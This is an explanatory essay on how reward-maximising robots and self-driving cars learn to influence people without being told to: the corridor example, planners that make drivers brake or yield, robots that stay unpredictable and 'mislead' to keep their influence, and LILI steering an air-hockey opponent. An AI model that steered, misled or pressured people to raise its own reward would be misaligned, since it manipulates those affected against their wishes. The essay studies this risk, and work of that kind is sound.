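# Robots that learn to influence people without being told to, and the risk of manipulation

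## How a reward-maximising robot comes to steer a person

Robots that share space with people change what those people do. A driver brakes when a self-driving car edges into the lane, and a pedestrian who has learned that a delivery robot always stops will walk straight at it. Sometimes the change helps the robot with its own task, and a robot trained to score as highly as possible on that task may then learn to cause the change, though nobody asked it to. Researchers in human–robot interaction use *influence* to mean changing another agent's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's own score. The influence is *emergent* when the score rewards only the task and not changing anyone's behaviour.

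Emergent influence is a safety concern partly because designers can easily miss it, since the task specification contains nothing about steering people. Some of this influence is useful, as when a car gets the gap it needs to merge, and people disagree about whether any of it is manipulation. The mechanism is simple, and a few ideas from reinforcement learning can explain it.

### Reward, policy and horizon

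*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. Reinforcement learning expresses those objectives as a single number, the *reward*. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the method in its opening chapter as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise that number. Nobody tells the robot which action is correct. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is its *policy*, and training means changing that policy.

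One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. It can search, recharge, or stay put and wait for someone to bring it a can. The rewards deliberately do not specify how it should find cans. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. The advice is sound, but it leaves the optimiser to find the method, and sometimes the method that earns the most reward involves influencing the people nearby.

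The reinforcement learning formalism does not treat people separately. Sutton and Barto define the *environment* as everything the agent cannot change at will, including the floor, the doors, the robot's own motors and anyone walking past. A person's habit of stepping aside is therefore a regularity in the environment, like a door opening when pushed.

A robot that acts many times collects many rewards, so the designer has to decide how to add them up. The *horizon* is how far into the future the sum reaches. For a task with a natural end, a plain total will do. For a task that goes on indefinitely, the usual device is *discounting*: a reward *k* steps ahead counts for g^k times its face value, where the discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then

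r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. At g = 0 only the present reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As g approaches 1, distant rewards count for almost as much as immediate ones. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − g), which is 10 when g is 0.9.

### A robot in a corridor

In this invented example, a robot and a person meet every day in a corridor too narrow for both. The robot receives a reward of 3 on a day when the person waits and lets it through, and 1 on a day when it gives way and arrives late. At first, the person never waits. If the robot refuses to give way once, they block each other and the robot receives 0 that day, but the person waits every day from then on.

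Giving way every day is worth 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). Holding ground once is worth 0 + 3g + 3g² + …, or 3g/(1 − g). The second sum is larger when 3g > 1, or g > 1/3.

| Discount factor g | Always give way | Hold ground once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 297 |

This reward has no term for influence and depends only on how the robot gets down the corridor. Yet at g = 0.9 the best policy includes a standoff that loses the robot a point that day and is worthwhile only because of the person's new habit. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introductory article, calls this pattern "sacrificing" behaviour: the learner gives up reward now to get more later. It is an ordinary feature of the method, and a robot needs the same ability to learn to recharge its battery.

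Holding ground can earn the robot more even over a short horizon. Without discounting, giving way earns 1 over one day and holding ground earns 0, but over two days holding ground earns 3 and giving way earns 2. If a more stubborn person gives in only after *k* days of standoff, holding out earns more as long as g^k is above 1/3. At g = 0.9, the robot therefore does better by blocking the corridor even if the person takes ten days to give in.

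The robot can learn all this by trial and error, without working it out in advance. Q-learning, a standard method that Barto describes, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus g times the best estimate available in the next situation. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. The robot tries holding its ground and receives 0, so giving way looks better at first. But it then receives 3 on each of the following days, and the estimate for "the person waits" rises towards 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. If training repeats the encounter with other people, real or simulated, the next time the robot holds its ground, its estimate for that action moves towards 0.9 × 30 = 27, because the action leads to the situation worth 30. That is well above the 10 that giving way every day is worth.

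Parekh and Losey apply the same logic in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), where they train a robot to maximise its reward over repeated interactions with a partner, with no hand-written rule for influencing them. In their motivating example, a robot and a person build towers together, and the robot gets the most reward if both reach for the closest block. Maximising reward over many rounds encourages the robot to guide the person towards that block, and they call influence "a natural outcome" of the optimisation.

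### The general form

Many robots plan with a model of the person instead of learning purely by trial. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, show that a range of earlier methods share one structure. In slightly simplified notation:

a* = arg max over a of R(s, a, h(s, a))

Here s is the starting situation and a is the robot's plan, a whole sequence of actions. The function h models the person, and h(s, a) is its prediction of what the person will do if the robot carries out a. R is the robot's own total reward over the horizon. The robot controls only a, but the person's predicted behaviour depends on a, so a search over plans is also a search over reactions. The robot chooses the plan that earns the most reward given the reaction h predicts. Sagheb and colleagues write that influential behaviours "naturally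 emerge" from solving this problem.

In the corridor, the robot compares two plans, with g = 0.9. If it always gives way, h predicts that the person will walk on, and R is 10. If it holds its ground once, h predicts that the person will wait from the second day on, and R is 27, so the robot holds its ground. If h instead predicted that the person would walk on regardless, a robot that held its ground for a day and then gave way would score 9, so it would give way from the start. The robot's behaviour towards people therefore depends heavily on how its model predicts they will respond.

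Most earlier work uses one of two families of model. The first treats the person as a reward-maximiser who sees the robot's plan and picks the best reply. This makes the encounter a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and can plan around the other's response. The second gives the person a *latent strategy*, a compact, unobserved description of how the person is currently behaving (driving aggressively or defensively, say), which changes between encounters in response to what the robot did. Sagheb and colleagues point out that both families assume the person's pattern of reaction stays fixed. The corridor example makes the strongest form of this assumption, since the person gives in once and then waits for ever.

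Real people are less compliant. In the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues that most resembles the corridor, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. The drone's reward was its forward speed, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. It received no reward for making people stop, but it could keep its speed when they did. Each participant crossed paths 25 times with a drone that planned using the Stackelberg model and 25 times with a drone whose reward had an extra term for keeping people uncertain about its aims.

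The plain task-reward drone spent significantly more time backing away than the other drone. Participants also insisted on going first more often as they got to know it, although the increase in its reversing time from the first eight crossings to the last eight was not statistically significant (p = .09). The evidence for a difference between the two drones is weaker than it looks, because the test has 327 degrees of freedom from only 11 people and so treats repeated crossings by the same person as independent. The result is still relevant to the corridor. A task reward gives a robot a reason to try for the right of way, but it does not guarantee that the person keeps yielding. The drone that kept its influence better had a reward that included more than the task.

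People also adapt to robots that give way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, note that developers commonly program automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians unconditionally. Pedestrians can then learn to assert priority every time, and the vehicle stalls, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox tested a game-theoretic model with a real vehicle and human subjects. In the model, the vehicle escapes the problem by posing a credible threat, either a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of intruding on someone's personal space. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well under the constrained safety conditions of the experiment. The corridor robot's starting position, stuck at 1 a day, is therefore realistic, and so is the gain from leaving it.

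### What counts as influence

Sagheb and colleagues formally define a new robot policy as *influential* if it has a higher expected cumulative reward than the robot's initial policy, and if the person interacting with it follows a policy different from their baseline. In their example, an autonomous car whose task is to keep traffic at a safe speed merges in front of a speeding driver. The driver switches from aggressive to defensive driving, and the car's reward goes up. The definition excludes a robot that startles people without gaining any reward, and one that gets better at its own job without changing what the person does.

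The definition, though, does not require the change in the person to cause the gain in reward. Suppose the corridor robot gets a faster motor. Its reward rises because it makes up lost time, and the person starts wearing headphones on the way past because they dislike the noise. Both conditions are met, even though the headphones did not contribute to the reward. The same paper's introduction is more precise, describing influential robots as causing a shift in behaviour "in a way that" improves the robots' performance. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, defined influence as robot actions that emerge from the robot's optimal policy and cause people nearby to change behaviour. That definition requires the robot to cause the change in behaviour, but leaves the link between that change and the reward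 implicit.

The causal reading is preferable, and it gives us a test, which is to hold the person's behaviour at the baseline and recompute the robot's reward. In the corridor, the reward then falls from 10 to 9 at best instead of rising to 27, so the whole gain comes from the change in the person's behaviour.

A smaller difficulty is that "policy" formally means a rule that takes the whole history of the interaction into account. The person in the corridor could have had one rule all along, to wait for any robot that has ever stood its ground. On a strict reading, that person's behaviour changed without any change in policy. Sagheb and colleagues' driving example suggests that they mean the change in behaviour, which is also what matters to the person in the corridor.

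The definition also covers influence that designers ask for. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller for repeated lane merging whose objective contains an explicit influence term. The term penalises the car when the human driver comes to see it as passive and easy to exploit, and an adjustable weight sets how much this matters relative to preserving the driver's trust. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot steer people into situations where their next move reveals their goal. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so a robot helper can find out sooner which one a person is making by bringing forward the step at which the recipes differ. Its planner weighs that information against progress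 on the task. In both systems, anyone who reads the objective can see that the robot will try to influence people, whereas finding emergent influence requires working out the objective's consequences or watching the robot.

Sagheb and colleagues distinguish *influence by action*, where the robot selects its behaviour to guide a person, from *influence by design*, which comes from features such as the robot's appearance, posture or assigned gender. A friendly face or a warm voice may make people more willing to cooperate, but a designer chose it and it stays the same whatever the robot is doing. Reward maximisation works on what a robot can vary from moment to moment, so the discussion from here on is about influence by action.

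## Robot cars that make human drivers give way

A self-driving car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles predicts where they will go and plans a path that avoids them. This is safe, but the car may wait a long time to merge into heavy traffic. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that also predicts how other drivers will react to the car's movements. The car got people to brake by merging in front of them, to move into a third lane by blocking the other two, and to go first at an intersection by backing up slightly. The researchers had not programmed any of these manoeuvres, or any way of signalling to drivers.

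Whether the influence was emergent depends on the car's reward, which varied between demonstrations. In some, the car was rewarded only for its own progress. In the experiment with human drivers, the reward also included a term for what the person did.

### How the car predicts a driver's reply

The planner has the general form given earlier. It searches over the car's plans and uses a model *h* to predict the driver's response to each. Sadigh and colleagues built *h* by assuming that drivers roughly maximise a reward of their own. They estimated that reward with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that best explains recorded behaviour.

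The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and distance from other cars. In the model, a stretch of driving that brings more reward is more probable, with probability proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the driver's total reward. The fitted weights are those that make the recorded driving most probable. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes.

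Once the weights are known, the driver's predicted response is the steering and acceleration that maximise R_H, with the car's plan held fixed. This Stackelberg model makes the strong assumption that the driver knows the car's plan for the whole horizon. Sadigh and colleagues keep the horizon short because, they argue, a person can guess what a car will do in the next moment or so. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then plans again from the new positions. The researchers did not expect the model to work in adversarial encounters.

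The car's prediction of how a driver will respond can change where it merges, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the driver gains 10 by keeping up speed and 7 by braking, and loses 100 in a crash. The car gains 5 by merging ahead and 3 by merging behind, and loses 10 in a crash. If the car cuts in, the driver does better to brake and gain 7 than to carry on and end up with 10 − 100 = −90. The car predicts this, so it expects 5 from merging ahead and does so. If it assumed the driver would carry on regardless, it would expect a crash and a total of 5 − 10 = −5, so it would merge behind.

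Real steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the planner improves its plan by following the slope of the car's reward. That slope has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H\*/du_R)

Here R_R is the car's total reward, u_R and u_H are the controls of the car and the driver, and u_H\* is the driver's predicted best reply. The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is the direct effect of the car's controls on its reward. The product that follows is the indirect effect through the driver. It multiplies how much the car's reward changes with the driver's actions by how much the driver's reply changes with the car's. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle sets du_H\*/du_R to zero, which removes the indirect effect.

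The size of the shift comes from the driver model:

du_H\*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The bracket measures how sharply the driver's reward falls on either side of their best choice. A driver who would lose a lot by departing from that choice barely changes it, so the car gains little by pushing. These formulas don't require R_R to include a term for the driver, so a plain task reward can make pushing worthwhile.

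### What the car earned reward for

In all three scenarios tested on people, the car's basic reward was for keeping up speed and avoiding collisions, and resembled the driver's own. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term that rewarded a particular change in the person's driving, and compared the results with those from the basic reward alone.

| Scenario | Term added to the reward | What the car did | Effect on human drivers |
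|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | Minus the square of the person's speed | Merged in front of the person | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < .0001 |
| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | The person's sideways position, favouring left in one version and right in the other | Occupied two lanes | Moved towards the favoured side, F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < .0001 |
| Intersection | A term favouring the person's going first | Backed up slightly | More people went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < .0001 |

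Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. They moved in the intended direction each time, though they did not match the simulated driver exactly. The p-values for the highway scenarios overstate the certainty of the results because they treat 160 or 227 observations from only ten people as independent. The intersection analysis handles this better because it includes the individual driver as a random factor. Despite the statistical problem, a model fitted to one person's driving was good enough to influence how ten people drove in a simulator.

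By the definition used here, though, the influence in this experiment was not emergent, because the designers gave the planner the goal of slowing the human driver. They did this by penalizing the person's speed, without specifying how to reduce it, and the planner found the method of cutting in front of them. This still matters for safety, because someone who approves the goal of slowing speeders may not have approved that method.

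### Influence as a by-product of getting somewhere

Sadigh and colleagues also gave the car only the task of reaching a destination as quickly as possible, with a simulated driver in its way, so any influence on the driver would emerge from that goal. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two plans. The car that models how the driver will respond merges ahead, predicting that the driver will brake, while the car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind.

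*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the work and found that the first kind of planning was more efficient. The paper also dropped the assumption that one set of weights fits every driver. The car assigns a probability to each of several driver types and gets extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about which type it faces. It therefore nudges towards the next lane or inches into an intersection to see whether the driver reacts. In an experiment with eight people, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone, the probing car identified whether they were attentive or distracted more accurately than a car that only observed. It backed off when the driver was distracted.

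The reward includes a specific term for the nudge, so the designers again asked for the influence. In one simulated case, however, the car also helped a driver merge, which its reward gave it no incentive to do. The car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether the driver wanted to merge, and the driver finished the merge sooner than with a car that only observed. The help was a side effect of testing the driver's intention, and there is no general reason to expect such side effects to be welcome. The group also reported that its ordinary reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the person's car or even into a collision.

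A car that plans further ahead drives more assertively. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues compared a short-horizon planner with two planners that added a longer-term game. The car earned more reward in the left lane. In an easy merge, the short-horizon car drifted slowly in front of the human-driven car, while the long-horizon cars cut across quickly and so collected the left-lane reward sooner. In a harder merge, the short-horizon car overtook but never moved into the left lane, while both long-horizon cars did. In another scenario, the long-horizon car tailgated the human-driven car until it changed lanes, then overtook it.

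A designer might not foresee tailgating, for example. A reward for being in a certain lane looks harmless, and a car that plans over a short horizon waits. If the car plans further ahead, the same kind of reward can make it worthwhile to crowd the driver in front, just as holding its ground became worthwhile for the corridor robot once g rose above 1/3.

### Drivers stop giving way

All these planners assume that a driver who brakes today will brake tomorrow. Sagheb and colleagues tested this by having people meet the same kind of car again and again. The car used the Stackelberg model and treated every encounter as a fresh game. Its reward at each moment was

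r_R = −(the person's speed) − 10 if the cars collide

so it earned nothing for its own progress. Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as keeping a driver to a safe speed, but the formula contains no safe speed. It pays for every further reduction, including a stop, and would pay more still for a person driving in reverse.

To predict how people would respond, the car assumed that they wanted to maximise the score shown on their screens, which was their speed minus 10 points for leaving the road and 100 for a collision. (The printed formula subtracts the 10 for being on the road, evidently a mistake.) A crash took 10 points off the car's score and 100 off the modelled person's. A person who cares that much about crashing will brake for almost any car that cuts in, so the car had good reason, under this model, to cut in. Soni and Fox's vehicle had the same kind of advantage over pedestrians.

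Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In the online version, 45 people watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got along the road.

People gave way at first but did so less over repeated encounters. Across all three settings combined, online participants chose to pass significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < .001). The change held for the highway and the intersection but was not significant at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = .248). Sagheb and colleagues point out that people rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

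The drivers in the simulator got further along the road in their last encounters with the robot car than in their first. The change was clearest at the roundabout, one of the three settings (t(9) = −5.6, p < .001). These drivers learned to anticipate the car and steer around it, while online participants learned to ignore it.

People may simply have got better at the simulator. Sagheb and colleagues partly addressed this by having the in-person drivers practise on empty roads until they reached expert scores. But an empty road gives no practice at dealing with another car, and the experiment had no comparison group that met a car with no incentive to slow them down, so some of the improvement could come from general skill in traffic. The online result is harder to explain this way, since choosing from a menu takes no driving skill.

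### Planning for people who adapt

Sagheb and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the fixed model of the person. They replaced it with a model that has two parts the robot cannot observe: the person's latent strategy, z, and the rule by which that strategy changes, φ. One such rule is "slow down if the car merges, otherwise speed up." The robot's actions affect both the strategy and the rule.

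At each step, the model works as follows:

1. The person acts according to the situation and their current strategy: a_H = π(s, z).
2. The strategy changes in response to what both sides just did, in the way the current rule dictates: z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ).
3. The rule itself changes, usually more slowly, in response to the same events: φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ).

The robot keeps a probability for each combination of z and φ. After every move, it raises the probability of the combinations that predicted the person's action well. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, taking into account their effects on the road, the strategy and the rule. In control theory this is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see some of the state (the cars' positions) and has to infer the rest.

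Suppose a robot car merges and the driver brakes. The robot infers that the driver is defensive and brakes when cut off. After several more merges, the driver starts to accelerate and close the gap. A Stackelberg planner cannot represent this change, so it keeps predicting that the driver will brake. The new planner assigns more probability to the driver's rule having changed, and it may stop merging because it predicts that the driver will now swerve around it. It can also predict such changes in advance. If repeated merging turns defensive drivers into aggressive ones, each merge makes later encounters harder for the robot, and the planner takes this into account before merging.

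Both older families of model are special cases. If z is the robot's announced plan and there is no φ, the result is the Stackelberg game. If φ never changes and the robot assumes that everything hidden will become visible at the next step, the result is the usual latent-strategy method. That assumption gives the robot no reason to test people, since it expects to learn what is hidden anyway.

The full problem can be solved exactly only in small cases, so Sagheb and colleagues used a solver that samples possible futures. They first tested it on simulated drivers who braked for the car until it had cut in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After that, the drivers took the initiative and expected the car to respond. A crash made them defensive again. Over 100 encounters, the new planner held these drivers back more than the Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions.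 The test somewhat favored the new planner, because its φ had exactly the two settings that the simulated drivers switched between. A robot that has learned such a rule can also limit how often it cuts in to stay below the threshold, and drivers may find this hard to distinguish from consideration.

In another simulation, the car was rewarded for passing the person and penalized for crashing, but the person's speed did not affect its reward. Some of the simulated drivers moved into whichever lane the car had last used to pass them. The new planner got drivers out of its way significantly more often than a latent-strategy planner (t(49) = −10.933, p < .001). This is emergent influence in the strict sense, although the drivers were only programs.

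### Keeping people guessing

The two experiments on people used different versions of the idea. Only one added a reward term for keeping the person uncertain.

The added term belonged to the drone described earlier. Solving the full problem in real time was impractical in flight, so Sagheb and colleagues used a shortcut that looks only one belief update ahead. In this version, φ is the person's own estimate of what the drone is trying to do. The drone maximised

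its task reward + λ × H(φ′)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets how much uncertainty is worth. If a person thinks it equally likely that the drone will or will not give way, H is 1 bit. If they are 90% sure, it is about 0.47 bits, so a drone with this reward gains by keeping people near the even split.

The drone switched at random between a bold setting, in which it backed off only when a person was very close, and a cautious one, in which it backed off much sooner. The plain Stackelberg drone always backed off at one fixed distance, which people could learn. The unpredictable drone spent less time reversing. In an earlier version of their work, Sagheb and colleagues write that designers typically build robots to reveal their intentions, but that a robot may "mislead" people to keep its influence. The drone kept people unsure whether it wanted to avoid a collision at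 all. The designers wrote this into the reward through the extra term, so it was not emergent.

The driving experiment gives more reason to think that a robot can become unpredictable without being told to. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the robot car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, or 180 encounters per person. One version used the plain Stackelberg planner, another added random jitter to that planner's actions, and the third used the new planner. All three had the same reward as in the 36-encounter study, which was the negative of the person's speed, minus 10 for a collision, and had no term for uncertainty.

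All three cars slowed people down or made them yield at first. By the end, people had learned to avoid being held up by the Stackelberg car and the jittery one, but the new planner's car was still crossing the intersection ahead of them. Over the whole experiment, people made less progress alongside the new planner's car than alongside either of the others, in both settings (p < .001). It also had fewer collisions than either at the intersection, though on the highway its collisions did not differ significantly from the jittery car's (p = .87).

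In ratings afterwards, participants found the new planner's car harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < .05) and the jittery car (p < .001), and they felt they had changed their own driving more because of it. Even with only 20 people, these ratings are more reliable because each person counts as one case, whereas the measures of progress and collisions count 600 encounters as if they were independent.

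People found the car harder to predict than one that moved partly at random, which suggests that jitter was not the source of the unpredictability. One possible explanation is that a predictable car loses influence over people, so a planner that accounts for this avoids becoming predictable. Nobody would find that tendency by reading the reward. The unpredictability could also be unrelated to influence. The solver estimates the best action from random samples of the future, which may have made the car behave inconsistently, and a planner that tracks many possible drivers is bound to look more complicated from outside. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but running the same solver against simulated drivers who cannot learn could do so. If the car were just as erratic with them, unpredictability would not be a means of influence.

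In either case, the car was rewarded for slowing people down, and participants lost points whenever it succeeded. The driving study is therefore evidence that a planner can keep influencing people against their wishes when it is designed to, but weaker evidence that it will find methods its designers did not ask for.

### Assertive cars on public roads

All the driving experiments above took place in simulators, mostly with one human driver at a time. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh's chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. The sources of the assertiveness are fairly clear in that research. The engineers chose the reward, the planning horizon and the assumption that the car moves first, and they estimated the weights in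 the driver model from data. The car then computed its manoeuvres by optimisation each time it planned, rather than following a policy learned by trial and error.

It is much harder to tell from the street whether a commercial robotaxi is influencing other drivers. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco of a driverless Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The manoeuvre is poor evidence of influence, even though it looks assertive, because going around a vehicle does not require its driver to do anything differently. The car could equally have misread the scene.

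Even if a robotaxi clearly forced its way into a gap, there could be several explanations. Engineers might have programmed the car to yield less readily. The car might have learned from recordings of human drivers who push in. Or it might have been trained in a simulation that rewarded progress, and learned there that other drivers brake when it pushes in. Only the last is emergent influence, and the merge would look the same in each case.

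A company could find out why its car pushes in by retraining it with the same reward in a simulator where the other vehicles replay recorded journeys and never react. The behaviour would persist if it came from a yield threshold set by hand or a habit copied from human drivers, but a car that had learned to push in because other drivers brake would no longer have a reason to.

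## An air hockey robot that changes where its opponent aims

The robot cars that slowed drivers down relied on a model of human driving that engineers had built in advance. A robot can also start with no model and learn from repeated play how its opponent reacts. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot this way to defend a goal in air hockey against a second robot, which fired pucks to the left, middle or right. The defending robot earned the most reward for blocking on the left, and by the end of training the second robot was firing more than a third of its shots there.

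The researchers call their method Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI). They write that the robot learns to influence others "without any explicit reward" for doing so, unlike software agents that other researchers have rewarded directly for influencing one another. They also trained an otherwise identical version of the robot that counted reward from only one shot at a time, so comparing the two shows the effect of a longer horizon.

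### Learning the opponent's habits

LILI divides play into *interactions*, each of which is one shot in air hockey. The opponent keeps the same latent strategy throughout an interaction and may change it before the next. The robot records only its own states, actions and rewards.

Two neural networks turn that record into a prediction. The *encoder* takes the record of one interaction and produces z, a short list of numbers standing for the strategy the opponent will use in the next one. The *decoder* exists to train the encoder. Training works like this:

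1. The robot draws two consecutive interactions from memory, say shots 7 and 8.
2. The encoder takes the record of shot 7 and produces a z for shot 8.
3. The decoder takes that z, along with the robot's states and actions during shot 8, and predicts the reward and the next state at each step.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that what really happened in shot 8 becomes more probable under the prediction.

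The quantity to maximise is the sum, over every step in memory, of

log p(next state, reward | state, action, record of the previous interaction)

The encoder is trained without a definition of a strategy or the number of strategies. Suppose the robot was standing in the middle during shot 8. Whether it earned a reward depends on where the puck went, so the decoder cannot predict the reward unless z carries information about the opponent's aim. That aim depends on what the robot did in shot 7, so the encoder has to capture this dependence. The encoder therefore serves as the function h in the general form given earlier, except that the robot learned it from its own rewards.

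A third network, the policy, chooses actions from the current state and z. It trains alongside the other two with *soft actor-critic*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise reward over many interactions, discounted by g as before. Each term in the sum is now the robot's total reward from one interaction. The one-interaction version, which the researchers call "LILI (no influence)", maximises the reward of each interaction separately. It has the same encoder and decoder, so it can learn equally well how the opponent will react next time, but its training doesn't reward actions for their effect on later interactions.

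The opponent's strategy is fixed within an interaction, so the robot can benefit from changing it only in later interactions. A robot that optimizes only for the current interaction therefore has no incentive to influence the opponent, though it can still predict the opponent's strategy.

### Trapping a target near the start

In the simplest experiment, a target takes the place of an opponent. The robot is a point on a flat surface and has to reach the target, which is somewhere on a circle and which the robot cannot see. At each time step, the robot's reward is minus its distance from the target. After each interaction, the target moves one step around the circle, counter-clockwise if the robot finished outside the circle and clockwise if it finished inside.

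The robot starts each interaction away from the centre, nearer the top of the circle, so a target at the top is quicker to reach. If, for illustration, the circle has radius 1 and the robot starts halfway between the centre and the top, a target at the top is 0.5 away and one at the bottom is 1.5 away. If the robot deliberately overshoots the target by 0.05, it loses 0.05 on its final steps and the target moves counter-clockwise. If it then undershoots by 0.05, the target moves back. By alternating, the robot keeps the target near the top and saves up to 1.0 of travel in every later interaction.

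LILI learned to do this. The project page, *latent strategies*, describes what it and three other trained policies did:

| Method | What it learns about the target | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic alone | Nothing | Went to the centre of the circle every time |
| LILAC, an earlier method | How the target moves, leaving out the robot's effect on it | Mispredicted where the target would be |
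| LILI, one interaction | How the target moves in response to the robot | Reached the target wherever it was |
| LILI | The same | Kept the target near the top, close to the start |

Going to the centre makes sense for a robot that cannot tell where the target is, because no point on the circle is very far from there. The important comparison is between the last two rows. The one-interaction version predicted the target correctly, so it had learned how finishing inside or outside the circle would affect the target. It did not use this to steer the target, because finishing just inside rather than just outside made almost no difference to the reward it was trained on.

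This is emergent influence in the strict sense, because the reward depends only on distance and the designers didn't reward any particular target position. They did choose an off-centre start, which makes some positions worth more than others, but most real tasks are uneven in this way without anyone arranging it. Someone reading "minus the distance to the target" probably wouldn't foresee that the robot would miss on purpose.

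The target is very easy to influence, though, because it follows one fixed rule with two outcomes. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (who also worked on LILI) made the task harder by giving the target four possible rules, two of which ignored the robot. After each interaction, there was a 1% chance that the rule would change. When LILI was trained this way and then tested on the original in-or-out rule, it finished every interaction inside the circle and failed to trap the target. In another test, the target moved by a fixed step that occasionally changed, and LILI did about as well as a robot that always goes to the centre. Parekh and Losey ran these tests to show the advantages of a successor to LILI, so they had a reason to look for its weak points. Still, the weakness follows from LILI's design, because its encoder assumes a single pattern of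 reaction, and a robot that can't tell how its partner will react can't reliably steer it.

### Blocking shots and moving them

The air hockey experiment used real robots. The striker followed a hand-written rule to aim away from where the defending robot had last blocked. The defender could not see where the striker was aiming and observed only the puck's vertical position, so it had to rely largely on its prediction to get into place.

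A defender moving at random blocked 18% of shots. Standard reinforcement learning, with no model of the opponent, raised this to 44%, and LILI reached 91%. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers write that the standard robot blocked only on its left side. This limited it to half of the shots at most, because the striker changed its aim after every shot.

Most of the 91% probably reflects prediction rather than influence. A defender that knew the striker's rule perfectly could block every shot without changing where the striker aimed. The evidence of influence is in the striker's aim. It spread its shots evenly between left, middle and right against the one-interaction version, but fired left 41% of the time against LILI. The researchers measured this over the last 200 interactions of training, so it amounts to 82 shots to the left, compared with about 67 for an even split. The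 Stanford AI Lab post attributes this to LILI getting the striker to alternate between left and middle.

The shift is small compared with the jump from 44% to 91%, but there was little room for a larger one, since a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row can fire left at most half the time. LILI raised the share of shots fired left by a little under half of the gap between a third and that limit.

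LILI also received a higher average reward per shot, 1.15 ± 0.05 compared with 1.0 ± 0.05 for the one-interaction version. If those margins are standard errors, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

How much of the gap came from influence is less clear. The robot earned a bonus of 1 for each block on the left, so eight extra left shots in every hundred could add at most 0.08 per shot, even if it blocked them all. That is about half of the 0.15 gap. The rest could also be influence, if the striker aimed less often at places where the robot was weak. But LILI could also have become slightly better at blocking, or the remainder could be noise, since it is no larger than the uncertainty in the comparison.

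### The bonus for blocking left

The claim that influence arises without explicit reward depends partly on how one reads that bonus. The Stanford AI Lab post says the researchers added it because it "incentivizes the agent to influence the opponent" into aiming left. Elsewhere the post says that shots to the left earn more because they are easier to block, which is a more natural-sounding reason. Ease of blocking would be a feature of the task, whereas the designers added the bonus because they hoped to see influence.

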